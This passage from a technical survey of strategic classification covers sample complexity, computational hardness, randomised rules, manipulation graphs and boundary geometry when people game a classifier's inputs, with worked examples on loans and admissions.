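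The strategic VC dimension can be infinite if the cost of a given change depends on who makes it, even with two features, linear rules and identical preferences. Sundaram and colleagues put n agents at the same point and mark 2^n spots on a circle around it, one for each subset of the agents. Each agent's reach is a polygon with corners at the spots for the subsets that include her, and at the mirror images of those spots. To admit one particular subset, the learner draws a line that separates that subset's spot from all the others and accepts everything beyond it. Only members of the subset can cross the line, because only their polygons have a corner at that spot. Since n can be any number, no sample is large enough to guarantee a good rule.

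These costs are strange, since with ten agents the region each agent can reach has 1,024 corners. The k + 1 bound still holds when costs differ in simpler ways. For example, a person whose cost for every change is twice everyone else's behaves exactly like a person who wants acceptance half as much, so the bound still covers her.

Outside the linear class, though, differences in preferences alone can raise the VC dimension. Sundaram and colleagues construct a class of rules that each accept a single input, again with one input for each subset of the n agents. The class has VC dimension 1, which stays at 1 when all agents value acceptance equally but rises to n when agent i values acceptance at i, for i from 1 to n. Moving to an input whose subset includes agent i has cost i for her, just low enough for her to move, while moving to any other input has cost i + 1.

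### When strategic ERM is fast

When no linear rule classifies every example correctly, finding the one with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, even without manipulation. Sundaram and colleagues therefore ask how hard it is to find a perfect rule when one exists. Without manipulation this is easy, because each example gives one linear inequality and standard software solves systems of these quickly.

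With manipulation, the inequalities are

- w·x + r ≥ b for each qualified agent,
- w·x + r < b for each unqualified agent,

and the weights must have length exactly 1, since their length sets the exchange rate between distance and points. Efficient solvers can handle "at most 1", but "exactly 1" is a different kind of constraint.

If every unqualified agent wants acceptance at least as much as every qualified agent does, the learner can solve the easier problem, scale the weights up to length 1 and adjust the bar, and all the inequalities still hold. Sundaram and colleagues call such populations "essentially adversarial". The term is a little misleading, because it includes the standard case in which everyone wants acceptance equally.

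| Preferences | Cost depends only on the change | Cost also depends on the person |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified agents want acceptance, qualified agents want rejection | fast | fast |
| Every unqualified agent wants acceptance at least as much as every qualified agent | fast | NP-hard |
| No restriction | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Strategic VC dimension | at most k + 1 | can be infinite |

Either difficulty can occur without the other. If costs vary from person to person and all agents are true adversaries, the learner can quickly find a rule that fits the sample, but that rule may classify other people poorly. If costs are uniform and preferences are unrestricted, a modest sample is enough, but finding the best rule for it may take too long.

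The proof that strategic ERM is hard under uniform costs uses the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of k whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. Sundaram and colleagues build a population whose inequalities keep every weight between −1/√k and 1/√k, so the weight vector can have length 1 only if every weight is at one end of that range. With three more agents, the weighted sum of the numbers must also be zero. The signs of the weights then split the list into two groups with equal sums, so a fast method for strategic ERM would also solve the partition problem quickly.

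Everyone in that population wants to be accepted, but some qualified agents want it more than some unqualified ones. This seems plausible, since strong students may well care more about a place at a selective college than weak students do. Still, the theorem concerns the worst case, and Sundaram and colleagues leave open whether a method other than strategic ERM could learn these rules efficiently.

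### Low regret on the wrong objective

Standard ERM needs only a correction to the threshold in the basic case, but low ordinary loss does not guarantee good performance after manipulation. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2019) shows that a rule with low ordinary loss can perform very badly once people manipulate their features, and that a rule that performs well after manipulation can have very high ordinary loss.

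The setting is a repeated game. In each round, the learner publishes a linear rule, an agent responds to it, and the learner sees the presented input and the true label. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed rule in hindsight. The fixed rule's loss can be calculated in two ways: external regret uses the inputs that agents actually presented, while Stackelberg regret uses the inputs they would have presented if the learner had published that rule. Standard online algorithms guarantee that external regret per round shrinks to zero.

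In Chen and colleagues' example, agents have a reach of 0.1 and the learner has only two rules. Rule A accepts when the two features add up to at least 1. Rule B accepts when the second feature is at most 0.25 plus half the first.

| Original input | Share | Qualified | Outcome under A | Outcome under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.5) | 5% | no | moves, accepted | moves, accepted |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 15% | no | accepted | moves, accepted |
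| (0.8, 0.9) | 5% | yes | accepted | rejected |
| (0.65, 0.3) | 75% | yes | moves, accepted | accepted |

The strategic loss is 20% for A and 25% for B, so A is the better rule. The other losses suggest the opposite:

| Rule | Loss on original inputs | Loss on inputs presented to A | Loss on inputs presented to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| B | 5% | 5% | 25% |

Standard ERM on the original inputs picks B by a huge margin, and collecting data after deployment doesn't help. If a learner publishes B, A would have misclassified 90% of the inputs she receives, so she has no external regret and no reason to switch. But her error in every round is five percentage points higher than if she had published A. If she publishes A, she does as well as she can, but B would have had an error of only 5% on the inputs she receives, so her external regret grows by 15 percentage points a round.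 In this setting, every sequence of rules with low external regret has high regret compared with publishing the best rule, and vice versa.

The learner in this example can't follow the recipe of running standard ERM and then raising the threshold, because her class doesn't contain a stricter version of either rule. With the full linear class, she could. The rule "accept when the first feature is at least 0.625" classifies all four original inputs correctly, and with its threshold raised by 0.1, it also classifies all four manipulated inputs correctly. Standard ERM can therefore still be useful for linear rules, but ordinary loss by itself guarantees nothing about strategic loss, and the recipe depends on a class that contains the shifted version of each of its rules.

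Chen and colleagues also identify two kinds of game in which one regret bounds the other. If each agent responds to a rule in the way that most harms the learner, Stackelberg regret never exceeds external regret, so a standard online algorithm is good enough. If each agent responds in the way that most helps her, the inequality reverses. Applicants fit neither case, because unqualified applicants harm the learner when they move and qualified applicants help her.

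For these mixed cases, Chen and colleagues propose an algorithm called Grinder. It requires the reach, α, and an oracle, a subroutine that supplies some extra information about the agents' original inputs. An agent's presented input lies within α of her original, so any input she might have presented under another rule lies within 2α of the one she did present. If another rule's boundary is more than 2α from the presented input, the learner can infer how that rule would have classified her. Grinder uses these inferences to divide up the space of rules, and its Stackelberg regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

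### Choosing the rule by lottery

When the learner shifts the threshold, her classifier is still linear. She can also choose from a larger class by publishing a lottery, which assigns each rule a probability and draws a rule separately for each person. Agents know the probabilities but choose their features before the draw. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) points out that the best lottery is never worse than the best single rule, because a lottery can put all its probability on one rule.

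In ordinary learning, choosing a classifier by lottery is never better than using the best classifier in the lottery, because the lottery's loss is the average of its classifiers' losses. This argument fails when people can manipulate their features, because they respond to the lottery as a whole. Someone who would move at most a distance of 1 for certain acceptance will move at most 0.5 for an even chance.

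*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which a randomized rule is more accurate than any deterministic one. Half the population is at 1 and unqualified, and half is at 2 and qualified. Moving from 1 to 2 costs 0.5, and acceptance is worth 1. No value above 2 exists, so the learner can't set a stricter threshold, and every deterministic rule ends up accepting everyone or no one. If the learner instead accepts everyone at 2 and a random half of those at 1, moving raises a person's chance of acceptance by only 0.5. That gain is no greater than the cost of moving, so nobody moves, and accuracy rises from 50% to 75%.

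The same thing happens in the threshold example with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, a true cutoff of 0.6 and a reach of 0.5, where every deterministic rule has an error of at least 10%. If the learner instead accepts a perfect score with probability 0.8 and rejects everything else, a perfect score is worth a fifth less and the reach shrinks to 0.4. Only people with scores of at least 0.6, all of them qualified, still find it worthwhile to move. The learner rejects one in five of them at random, which gives an error of 8%.

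Choosing at random between linear rules can also classify agents correctly when no single linear rule can. Sundaram and colleagues place a qualified agent on a line exactly halfway between two unqualified ones. Any linear rule that accepts the middle agent must also accept at least one of the others, wherever its boundary lies. They then toss a coin between two linear rules whose boundaries cross in front of the qualified agent. Acceptance is worth 2, and the cost of moving is squared distance. The qualified agent can reach the crossing, where both rules accept her, at a cost of 1.95, so she moves. For each unqualified agent, an even chance of acceptance is worth 1 but costs 1.06, and certain acceptance costs at least 2.99, so neither moves and all three agents are classified correctly.

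A lottery cannot help if one deterministic rule is already perfect after manipulation. In this section's basic case, such a rule exists whenever a linear rule fits the original inputs perfectly and the bar can be raised far enough. Sundaram and colleagues add a second case, in which agents move for free within a fixed region, as most work on adversarial examples assumes. If a lottery is perfect in that case, so is every rule in it, because an unqualified agent who could reach an input that even one of the rules accepts would go there and sometimes be accepted. The argument fails when no lottery is perfect, and Sundaram and colleagues give an example with free moves in which randomising lowers the error.

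Geary and Gouk offer a general test for when a lottery is strictly better. It requires that the best single rule make some mistakes and that there be two equally good rules with no best response in common. Their proof, however, assumes that an agent's best response is the one that is worst for the learner, which is false for qualified agents. Suppose a college can require either of two certificates. 90% of applicants are qualified and hold neither, and each certificate would cost them 0.9 when admission is worth 1. The rest are unqualified and hold both. Either requirement alone has an error of 10%, and both of Geary and Gouk's conditions hold. If the college tosses a coin between the two, one certificate gives only an even chance of admission and the pair costs 1.8, so no qualified applicant gets either one and the college is wrong about everybody. No other mix gets below 10%. The test is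 reliable only if gaming by unqualified people is the main source of error.

It is also unclear how much data a learner needs to find a good lottery. Geary and Gouk derive a bound that depends only on the complexity of the original class of deterministic rules. The bound can't hold in general, because it would make the class of Filmus and colleagues easy to learn, even though that class's VC dimension rises from 1 to infinity under manipulation. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) describe randomised algorithms for the online version as "largely underexplored".

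### Why a lottery is hard to keep

A randomised rule can give different decisions to two people with identical features. Braverman and Garg note that the law may require identical outcomes in such cases, and Podimata calls using randomised rules legally problematic. Geary and Gouk concede that regulation may limit their use, but suggest that the regulations may need rethinking.

Even where a lottery is legal, the learner has a motive to abandon it after people have responded. In the threshold example, everyone with a perfect score at that point is qualified and nobody else is, so the learner could accept all of them and make no mistakes. But if applicants expect her to do so, the unqualified people between 0.5 and 0.6 will move too, and the error will return to 10%. Braverman and Garg prove that in their one-dimensional model, whenever a lottery is more accurate than every deterministic rule,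 the learner can do even better by abandoning it after people have responded. Competition makes the problem worse, because one college among many has little influence on how applicants prepare and so gains little by turning away good candidates at random.

Braverman and Garg define efficiency as accuracy minus the cost to qualified people of changing their features. They prove that under the most efficient rule in their model, nobody changes their features, because the chance of acceptance never rises faster than the cost of the change. In the threshold example, such a rule could raise the chance steadily from 0 at a score of 0.35 to 1 at 0.85. Its error is 12.5%, compared with 8% for the lottery on perfect scores, but it saves qualified people an average of 0.4 each, or 0.16 across the whole population. A learner who cares only about accuracy would choose the lottery on perfect scores, even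 though applicants would bear that extra cost.

Braverman and Garg propose putting the randomness into the measurement. In their example with inputs 1 and 2, suppose the learner sees only a test result. People at 2 always get a result of 2, and people at 1 get it half the time. The deterministic rule "accept a result of 2" then gives nobody a reason to change their input at a cost of 0.5, and it is right 75% of the time, whereas no deterministic rule could beat 50% when the learner saw the inputs exactly. People with the same result now get the same decision, and the learner can't break her promise to ignore the exact input because she never sees it. The test's randomness still lets in half the unqualified people.

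## Finite lists of possible changes: the manipulation graph

Distance is a poor description of many of the changes people make. A freelancer can ask her main client to put her on the payroll, which makes her look like an employee to a bank. A student can move to a school where her class rank will be higher. These are separate options, each available only to some people, and it makes little sense to measure the distance between them.

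Zhang and Conitzer therefore leave out costs and record only which inputs each agent can present. Later papers call this record a manipulation graph. Every possible input is a node, and an arrow from x to x′ means that an agent at x can present x′ and would do so to be accepted. A cost function can be turned into a graph by drawing an arrow wherever the change costs less than acceptance is worth. Podimata describes a version with a cost on each arrow, in which agents can follow several arrows and incur the total cost. This version is equivalent to the one without costs if each input gets a direct arrow to every input it can reach for a total cost below the value of acceptance.

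An agent whom the rule rejects follows one of her arrows to an accepted input, if there is one. So the induced classifier accepts x exactly when the rule accepts x or some input at the end of an arrow from x. The degree of the graph, k, is the largest number of arrows leaving any node, so no agent has more than k possible changes.

### Five loan applicants

Suppose a bank has records of five past applicants, and their profiles are the only ones that exist.

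| Applicant | Original profile | Would repay | Can also present as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | unemployed | no | freelancer |
| Ben | casual worker | no | unemployed, freelancer |
| Cara | freelancer | yes | employee |
| Dev | employee | yes | freelancer |
| Eve | pensioner | yes | nothing else |

Anyone of working age can register as a freelancer, but only someone with a real client can get onto a payroll. Ben has the most options, so k is 2. The bank may accept any set of profiles, and these four rules show what is at stake:

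| Profiles the rule accepts | Mistakes on original inputs | Mistakes after manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| freelancer, employee, pensioner | 0 | 2 |
| employee, pensioner | 1 | 0 |
| pensioner | 2 | 2 |
| all five | 2 | 2 |

Standard ERM picks the first rule, which fits the records perfectly. Once the bank publishes it, Ana and Ben register as freelancers and get loans they won't repay. Strategic ERM picks the second rule. Cara moves onto a payroll and gets her loan, while Ana and Ben can't make any change that would qualify them.

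With labels of 0 and 1 and a sample of m examples, the quantity that strategic ERM minimises is

(1/m) Σ | max h(x′) − y_i |

where the maximum runs over x_i itself and every x′ that x_i has an arrow to. The calculation goes forwards, from each original input to the most favourable input the agent could present.

### When one change leads to another

Ana can present as a freelancer and a freelancer can present as an employee, but Ana can't present as an employee. Zhang and Conitzer call a graph transitive if it has no such gaps, so that x can present as x″ directly whenever x can present as x′ and x′ can present as x″. In their opening example, which has a transitive graph, a financial institution selects customers by their savings. Customers can hide money by moving it to another account before the statement date, but they can't show money they don't have. Every balance therefore has an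 arrow to every lower balance, and a customer can reach in one step any balance they could reach in two.

If the institution wants customers with high savings, nobody gains by hiding money, but if it is a charity that wants customers with low savings, everyone can qualify by hiding money. In either case, a rule admits everyone whose balance is at least the lowest accepted one, so the induced class contains only thresholds. Its VC dimension is 1, even if the learner may choose from all possible rules, a class of infinite VC dimension.

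If the graph is transitive, the learner can also publish the induced classifier itself, and everyone gets the same decision as before without changing anything. This works because the induced classifier is then what economists call incentive-compatible, meaning that it gives nobody a reason to misreport. On a graph, a rule is incentive-compatible if it accepts x whenever x has an arrow to an accepted input. Zhang and Conitzer prove that the induced classifier of every rule is incentive-compatible exactly when the graph is transitive.

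The bank can't do this. Its best rule accepts employees and pensioners, but the induced classifier also accepts freelancers. If the bank published the induced classifier, it would again have the rule that Ana and Ben can game. The best incentive-compatible rules on its graph make two mistakes out of five. *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (Lechner and Urner, 2022) gives a more extreme example. If the inputs are whole numbers and everyone can move up or down by one, the only incentive-compatible rules accept everyone or no one.

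For transitive graphs, Zhang and Conitzer derive a sample bound that doesn't depend on the hypothesis class. It replaces the VC dimension in the usual bound with the size of the largest set of inputs in which none can present as another. In the savings example, this number is 1. If applicants may instead leave out any of ten optional documents, there are 1,024 possible files, so the class of all rules has VC dimension 1,024. The largest set of files in which none can be turned into another by leaving out documents consists of the 252 files with exactly five documents. A learner who considers all possible rules would therefore need about a quarter as many examples as without manipulation.

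Computing the best rule is easy on a transitive graph too. Zhang and Conitzer turn it into a minimum-cut problem, which asks how to split a network in two by cutting links with the least total weight. Standard software solves this quickly. Each person in the sample is a node, and misclassifying her means cutting a link of weight 1. Links of infinite weight ensure that anyone who can present as an accepted input is also on the accepted side. The minimum cut then gives the rule with the fewest mistakes. This doesn't conflict with the NP-hardness result of Hardt and colleagues, because the graphs in their proof are not transitive. In those graphs, two successive changes can each be worthwhile when the direct change is not.

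### Why the VC dimension grows like d log k

Most graphs are not transitive, and for those the hypothesis class matters again. Cohen and colleagues show that every class that is learnable without manipulation remains learnable with it, provided that k is finite. If H has VC dimension d, the induced class has VC dimension at most on the order of d log k, up to a factor logarithmic in d.

The proof counts labelings. Each of n inputs has at most k arrows, so the inputs and everything they can turn into make up at most n(k+1) nodes. Two rules that agree on all these nodes also lead to the same final decisions for the n inputs. The number of patterns of final decisions is therefore at most the number of ways H can label n(k+1) nodes.

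A standard result called Sauer's lemma limits that number. A class of VC dimension d can label N points in at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d) ≤ (eN/d)^d

ways, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of N. This grows like a power of N, while the number of conceivable patterns, 2^N, grows exponentially. If the induced class can label the n inputs in all 2^n ways, then

2^n ≤ ( e·n(k+1)/d )^d

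and taking logarithms gives

n ≤ d · log₂( e(k+1)·n/d )

The left side grows faster than the right, so n can't exceed a constant times d log k once k is at least 2. (Cohen and colleagues use a looser count of the labelings and get d log(kd). The version of the lemma given here removes the d inside the logarithm.)

For linear rules on two features, d is 3. With the exact sum from Sauer's lemma, the VC dimension of the induced class is at most 10 when each person has one option, 20 when she has ten, 32 when she has a hundred and 43 when she has a thousand. Each tenfold increase in the number of options adds only ten to twelve. The number of training examples grows in the same proportion, to the order of

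( d log k + log(1/δ) ) / ε²

or the same with ε in place of ε², up to a further logarithmic factor, if some rule in the class is perfect after manipulation. The guarantee holds only as long as the labels stay fixed. When changes can make people qualified, *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) gives a class whose induced class has finite VC dimension but for which no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below 1/16.

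Cohen and colleagues also show that the factor log k is sometimes unavoidable. In their construction with k = 8, three applicants can each add a reference from any one of eight companies, numbered 000 to 111 in binary. There is one rule for each company. The rule for company 101 accepts that company's reference from the first and third applicants, because the first and third digits are 1, and rejects everything else.

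Before applicants respond, these rules have VC dimension 1, because no pair of inputs can be labeled in all four ways. No rule accepts references from two different companies. If two references come from the same company, that company's rule labels them in one fixed way and every other rule rejects both. Once applicants respond, the VC dimension rises to 3, which is log₂ 8, because each of the eight rules admits a different subset of the three applicants. For example, the rule for company 101 admits the first and third applicants, and the rule for 010 admits only the second. With d separate copies of this construction, the VC dimension rises from d to d log₂ k.

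Without a limit on k, then, the VC dimension of the induced class has no limit either. Zhang and Conitzer had already shown that it can rise from 1 to any number, and even to infinity, using rules that each accept a single input. To reach d, their graph needs an agent with 2^(d−1) options. Every agent has infinitely many options when features vary continuously, and a later section shows that this can make a simple class unlearnable.

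Long lists don't always make learning harder. The savings example has infinitely many arrows and is easier to learn than the problem without manipulation. If anyone can present as anyone, a rule that accepts even one input accepts everyone. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) concludes from this case that no non-trivial class is learnable for every possible graph, if learning means getting the error close to zero. The error can stay high because the induced class contains only two rules, "accept everyone" and "reject everyone", but a small sample is enough to tell which is better.

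Cohen and colleagues estimate that strategic ERM takes about k times as much computation as standard ERM, because the learner has to check up to k neighbours of each input. This estimate holds for evaluating a given rule, but finding the best rule can be much harder. In the population Hardt and colleagues use in their proof, strategic ERM is NP-hard, even though standard ERM over all rules is trivial because the learner can accept the qualified inputs.

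### What the learner has to observe

To run strategic ERM, the learner needs each sampled agent's original input, label and list of options, but not the rest of the graph.

If she sees only what agents present, she can still collect original inputs by accepting everyone or rejecting everyone for a while, as the first section explained. Cohen and colleagues assume that she learns the true label whatever she decides, so either policy works in their model. A bank would have to accept everyone, because it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

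The learner can spend a month accepting everyone only because mistakes during training don't count. Cohen and colleagues study a repeated game in which they do. They show that if the learner sees inputs only after publishing each rule, the number of mistakes any deterministic algorithm must make can grow in proportion to k, but it grows only with log k if she sees each original input before publishing the rule.

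Now suppose the learner doesn't know the graph but has a finite set of candidates, one of which is correct. Cohen and colleagues let the learner see each agent's original input x before publishing a rule. The learner publishes a rule that accepts everything except x. The agent then follows one of its arrows at random, revealing one of its options but never the whole list.

A graph and a rule fit the data together when the graph contains every observed arrow and the rule would make no mistakes on the sample if the graph were right. Choosing any such pair doesn't work, because a graph with too many arrows fits just as well as the true one. In the loan example, suppose the chosen graph has all the true arrows plus two false ones, from freelancer to pensioner and from employee to pensioner. It contains every arrow the bank could ever observe. If it were right, "accept only pensioners" would be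 a perfect rule, because Cara and Dev could present as pensioners. In fact they can't, so the rule wrongly rejects both.

Cohen and colleagues fix the method by penalizing degree. Among all the pairs that fit, the learner chooses the one whose graph gives the sampled agents the fewest options in total. The true loan graph has five arrows and the false one has seven, so the learner rejects the false one.

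The penalty works in general for two reasons. If the chosen graph lacked one of an agent's true arrows, she would follow that arrow with a probability of at least 1/k, so a large sample would probably expose the omission. And since the chosen graph has no more arrows on the sample than the true one, it can't have more false arrows than missing ones. Both numbers must therefore be small. The required sample is roughly of the order of

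( d log k + k log|G| ) / ε

where |G| is the number of candidate graphs. With d = 3, k = 10 and a thousand candidates, the second term is ten times the first, so most of the data goes into finding out what people can do. Some dependence on log|G| is unavoidable, even when every agent has at most one option.

The guarantee is much weaker if none of the candidates is correct. The learner can't directly estimate how often a candidate gets someone's list wrong, because she never sees a whole list. Cohen and colleagues instead minimise a substitute for this error rate that is accurate only up to a factor of about k. If the best candidate is wrong about 2% of people and k is 10, then under their inequalities the chosen one could be wrong about as many as 60%.

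### Counting manipulation as an error

Lechner and Urner change the objective instead of limiting the graph. Their strategic manipulation loss is 1 in either of two cases:

- the rule is wrong about the agent's original input;
- the rule rejects her original input, but she has an arrow to one that it accepts.

This judges qualified people by their original input and unqualified people by the best input they can present. It differs from the strategic loss only when the rule rejects a qualified agent's original input but she can change it to one the rule accepts. The strategic loss counts her as a success, while Lechner and Urner count her as an error because the rule forced her to manipulate.

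An example shows Lechner and Urner's motivation. Applicants have scores from 1 to 4, those with 3 or 4 are qualified, and everyone can raise their score by one point. Accepting only a score of 4 always minimizes the strategic loss, because people at 3 can reach 4 and people at 2 can't. Suppose 1% of applicants are at 2 and 40% are at 3. The rule then keeps out the 1% but makes the 40% manipulate their scores to be accepted. Lechner and Urner's loss is 40% for this rule and 1% for accepting scores of 3 or more, so their learner chooses the lenient rule. If the two percentages were swapped, it would choose the strict one.

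Minimising Lechner and Urner's loss can considerably reduce accuracy. In the first section's threshold example, where people at 0.6 or above are qualified and the reach is 0.1, a threshold of 0.7 classifies everyone correctly after manipulation. But every threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 has a loss of 10%, so a learner minimising the loss would have no reason to choose 0.7 over 0.6, even though 0.6 admits a tenth of the population by mistake.

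In return, the new loss makes every class of finite VC dimension learnable on any manipulation graph, with no limit on degree. Lechner and Urner prove this by adapting a result about adversarial examples. They also show that some classes, even one of VC dimension 1, can be learned only "improperly", meaning that the learner must be allowed to publish a rule from outside H.

Zhang and Conitzer's construction helps to explain the difference. Each of their rules accepts one input, and a group of agents can be accepted only by moving to that input. Under the strategic loss, the learner has to find the rule that admits the right subset of the group, and there may be infinitely many subsets to tell apart. Under Lechner and Urner's loss, a qualified member of the group counts as an error whichever rule the learner picks, so admitting her doesn't reduce the loss. Rejecting everyone is then close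 to the best option, and an improper learner can do that. So the problem becomes learnable partly because finding the right rule, which was the hard part, no longer reduces the loss.

The loss is also robust to small errors in the graph. Lechner and Urner define the distance between two graphs as the largest share of the population, over all rules in H, for whom the graphs disagree about whether a person rejected by the rule could get accepted by manipulating. A rule's loss on the true graph is at most the sum of its ordinary loss, the share of people it rejects who could get accepted by manipulating according to the assumed graph, and this distance. Since the distance doesn't involve labels, the learner can estimate it from unlabeled data, but she has to see every option open to each person in the sample.

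### Graphs that the learner must discover

Complete lists of possible changes are hard to get, and so are new labels. A university that changes its admission criteria every year, for example, has to wait several years to see who graduates. In *Strategic Classification with Unknown User Manipulations* (Lechner, Urner and Ben-David, 2023), the learner starts with one labeled sample of original inputs. In each round, the learner then publishes a rule and sees only an unlabeled sample of what people present in response. The paper keeps the loss of Lechner and Urner, and assumes that a person who can gain acceptance through an available change does so, though not necessarily through the one with the lowest cost.

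Their main results require the candidate graphs to be nested, so that of any two, one allows everything that the other allows. For example, everyone may be able to raise a score by up to r, with r unknown. The learner can then find a good rule by binary search:

1. Use the labeled sample to draw up a short list of values of r. For each level of loss, in steps of ε, keep the largest r at which some rule still achieves that level.
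2. Publish the best rule for the middle value on the list.
3. Look at the new sample. If people have moved farther than this value allows, discard it and all smaller ones.
4. Otherwise discard the larger ones. Either r is no larger than assumed, or the difference hardly affects the rule's loss.
5. Repeat with the values that remain.

The number of rounds is on the order of log(1/ε). With steps of one percentage point, there are about 100 values, and seven halvings narrow them to one.

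If some rule in H has zero loss on the true graph, the learner needs only one round and no manipulated data. She chooses the rule that keeps zero loss on the sample for the largest possible r. Overestimating r is harmless here because Lechner and Urner's loss never falls when people gain options, so a rule with zero loss on the larger graph also has zero loss on the true one. The strategic loss can fall when people gain options, so overestimating r can do harm. In the threshold example, a learner who prepared for a reach of 0.2 would publish a threshold of 0.8, which the qualified people between 0.6 and 0.7 could not reach.

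All of this assumes that two people with the same original input have the same options. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) drops that assumption. For example, a wealthy student can retake a test more often than a poor one with the same grades, and a college doesn't know how many times either could retake it. Strategic ERM is impossible in this setting, because the learner never sees anyone's list of possible changes and can't work out how a past applicant would have responded to a different rule.

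Shao and colleagues return to the strategic loss and assume that H is finite and contains a perfect rule. The number of examples the learner needs depends on what the learner sees and on the form of the agents' options. In the table, "ball" means that each agent can move in any direction up to a distance specific to that agent, and "any list" means that an agent's options can be arbitrary. The entries omit constants and minor logarithmic factors.

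| What the learner sees | Ball of unknown radius | Any list |
|---|---|---|
| original input before publishing, manipulated input after | log\|H\| / ε | \|H\| / ε |
| both inputs, but only after publishing | at most log²\|H\| / ε, or at least \|H\| / ε if the final rule must come from H | \|H\| / ε |
| only the manipulated input | unknown, but at least \|H\| / ε for methods that learn only from mistakes | \|H\| / ε |
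| neither input | \|H\| / ε | \|H\| / ε |

With a thousand rules and ε = 0.05, log|H| / ε is about 200 and |H| / ε is 20,000. The larger figure is no better than what you would get by trying the rules one at a time.

Shao and colleagues illustrate the most favourable case with a teacher who knows her students' abilities from class before she sets a take-home essay, for which they may use ChatGPT. If each student can move their input anywhere within a ball around the original, the learner can order the rules by the distance from the original input to the nearest input each rule accepts, and publish the middle rule. If that rule rejects a qualified student, every rule at least as far away would have rejected the student too. If it accepts an unqualified student, every rule at least as near would have accepted the student too. Each mistake therefore eliminates half of the remaining rules.

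With arbitrary lists there is no such order, and seeing that someone can satisfy one rule reveals little about which others they can satisfy. In the proof of the lower bound, all agents have the same original input and differ only in their options, so knowing the original input does not help the learner. Cohen and colleagues avoid this difficulty because in their model everyone with the same input has the same list, so each observed arrow also gives information about the next person who starts from that input.

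## Neural networks and other flexible classifiers

Neural networks are universal approximators, which means that a large enough network can come arbitrarily close to almost any pattern of acceptance and rejection. In ordinary learning, this flexibility is the main reason to prefer them to linear rules. But when people respond to the classifier, the shape of the induced classifier matters, and a learner who can publish any boundary may be unable to induce the one she wants.

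Suppose again that the cost of manipulation is straight-line distance and that everyone has the same reach, α. A linear rule then induces another linear rule, with its boundary α further back. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld found that manipulation smooths a curved boundary in only one direction, though they initially guessed that it would smooth the boundary in general.

### From the published boundary to the induced one

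An agent is accepted if the original classifier accepts some input within α of her own. The induced classifier therefore accepts every point in a disc of radius α (or a ball, if there are more than two features) around each input that the original classifier accepts. This expands the accepted region by α on every side and shrinks the rejected region.

Now take a single point x on the published boundary and look for the agents who can only just get in by moving to x. They start exactly α away and have no accepted input closer to them. Their original inputs are the part of the induced boundary that x produces. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld distinguish four cases:

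- **One-to-one.** If the boundary is smooth at x and bends gently, there is exactly one such agent. She starts on the rejected side, straight back from the boundary.
- **Wipeout.** Sometimes there is no such agent, because everyone who starts α away from x can reach another accepted input more cheaply. This happens at the tip of a narrow bay of rejected inputs, or when another stretch of the boundary lies close by. Small changes to the boundary at x then affect nobody's final decision.
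- **Expansion.** If the accepted region has an outward corner at x, then x is the closest accepted input for a whole fan of agents, who start from an arc of radius α around it. The corner becomes a rounded edge.
- **Collision.** Several boundary points may be equally close to the same agent. The induced boundary then usually has a kink at her input, even if the published boundary is smooth.

The curvature κ at a point is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits the boundary best there. It is positive if the centre of that circle is on the accepted side and negative if it is on the rejected side. In the one-to-one case manipulation adds α to the radius, counted as negative when κ is, so the curvature of the induced boundary is

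1 / (1/κ + α) = κ / (1 + ακ)

For a reach of 2, this gives:

| Published classifier | κ | Induced curvature | Induced classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepts a disc of radius 0.1 | 10 | 0.48 | accepts a disc of radius 2.1 |
| accepts a disc of radius 1 | 1 | 1/3 | accepts a disc of radius 3 |
| has a straight boundary | 0 | 0 | has a straight boundary, 2 further back |
| rejects a disc of radius 5 | −0.2 | −1/3 | rejects a disc of radius 3 |
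| rejects a disc of radius 2.5 | −0.4 | −2 | rejects a disc of radius 0.5 |
| rejects a disc of radius 1 | −1 | none | accepts everyone |

However small the accepted disc is, the induced curvature can't exceed 1/α, which is 1/2 here, because even a single accepted input lets in a disc of radius 2. A rejected disc has no such limit and becomes more sharply curved as it shrinks, until it disappears. So manipulation flattens the outward bulges of the accepted region and sharpens its dents.

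Manipulation can also change the number of separate regions. A rejected corridor narrower than 2α disappears, merging the accepted areas on either side. If the corridor connected two large rejected areas, they become separate, and the induced boundary may have more pieces than the published one.

### Boundaries that no classifier can induce

If an induced classifier accepts someone, she can reach some accepted input x′ within α of her own. Everyone else within α of x′ can reach it too, so every accepted person lies in a disc of radius α in which everyone is accepted. Conversely, the learner can induce any union of such discs by accepting their centres.

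Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld list four kinds of region that no classifier can induce:

- an accepted region too small to contain a disc of radius α,
- an accepted strip narrower than 2α,
- a region whose boundary has curvature above 1/α anywhere,
- a region with an outward corner between straight edges.

The restriction on corners affects many common networks. A network built from rectified linear units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, has a boundary made of flat pieces. The learner can publish such a boundary, but the induced boundary rounds off any outward corners. A bigger network doesn't help, because the limit comes from what agents can do. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld conclude that universal approximators are no longer universal once people respond, and this applies to networks, polynomials, kernel methods and boosted trees.

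The learner's loss of accuracy depends on the reach. A boundary with even one corner can't be induced, but rounding the corner may hardly affect accuracy. Suppose qualified people are spread evenly over a square with side 1 and everyone else is outside it. With a reach of 0.1, the learner can induce the same square with slightly rounded corners, which wrongly rejects 0.9% of the qualified people. With a reach of 0.6, no disc of that radius fits inside the square, so she can't accept anyone in it without also accepting part of the area outside. The loss of universality is therefore serious mainly where qualified and unqualified people lie within about one reach of each other.

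Some of a flexible class's freedom is also redundant. If the learner rejects a single input in the middle of an accepted area, anyone who starts there changes their input slightly and is accepted anyway. Infinitely many published classifiers can lead to the same final decisions in this way.

### A qualified person between two unqualified ones

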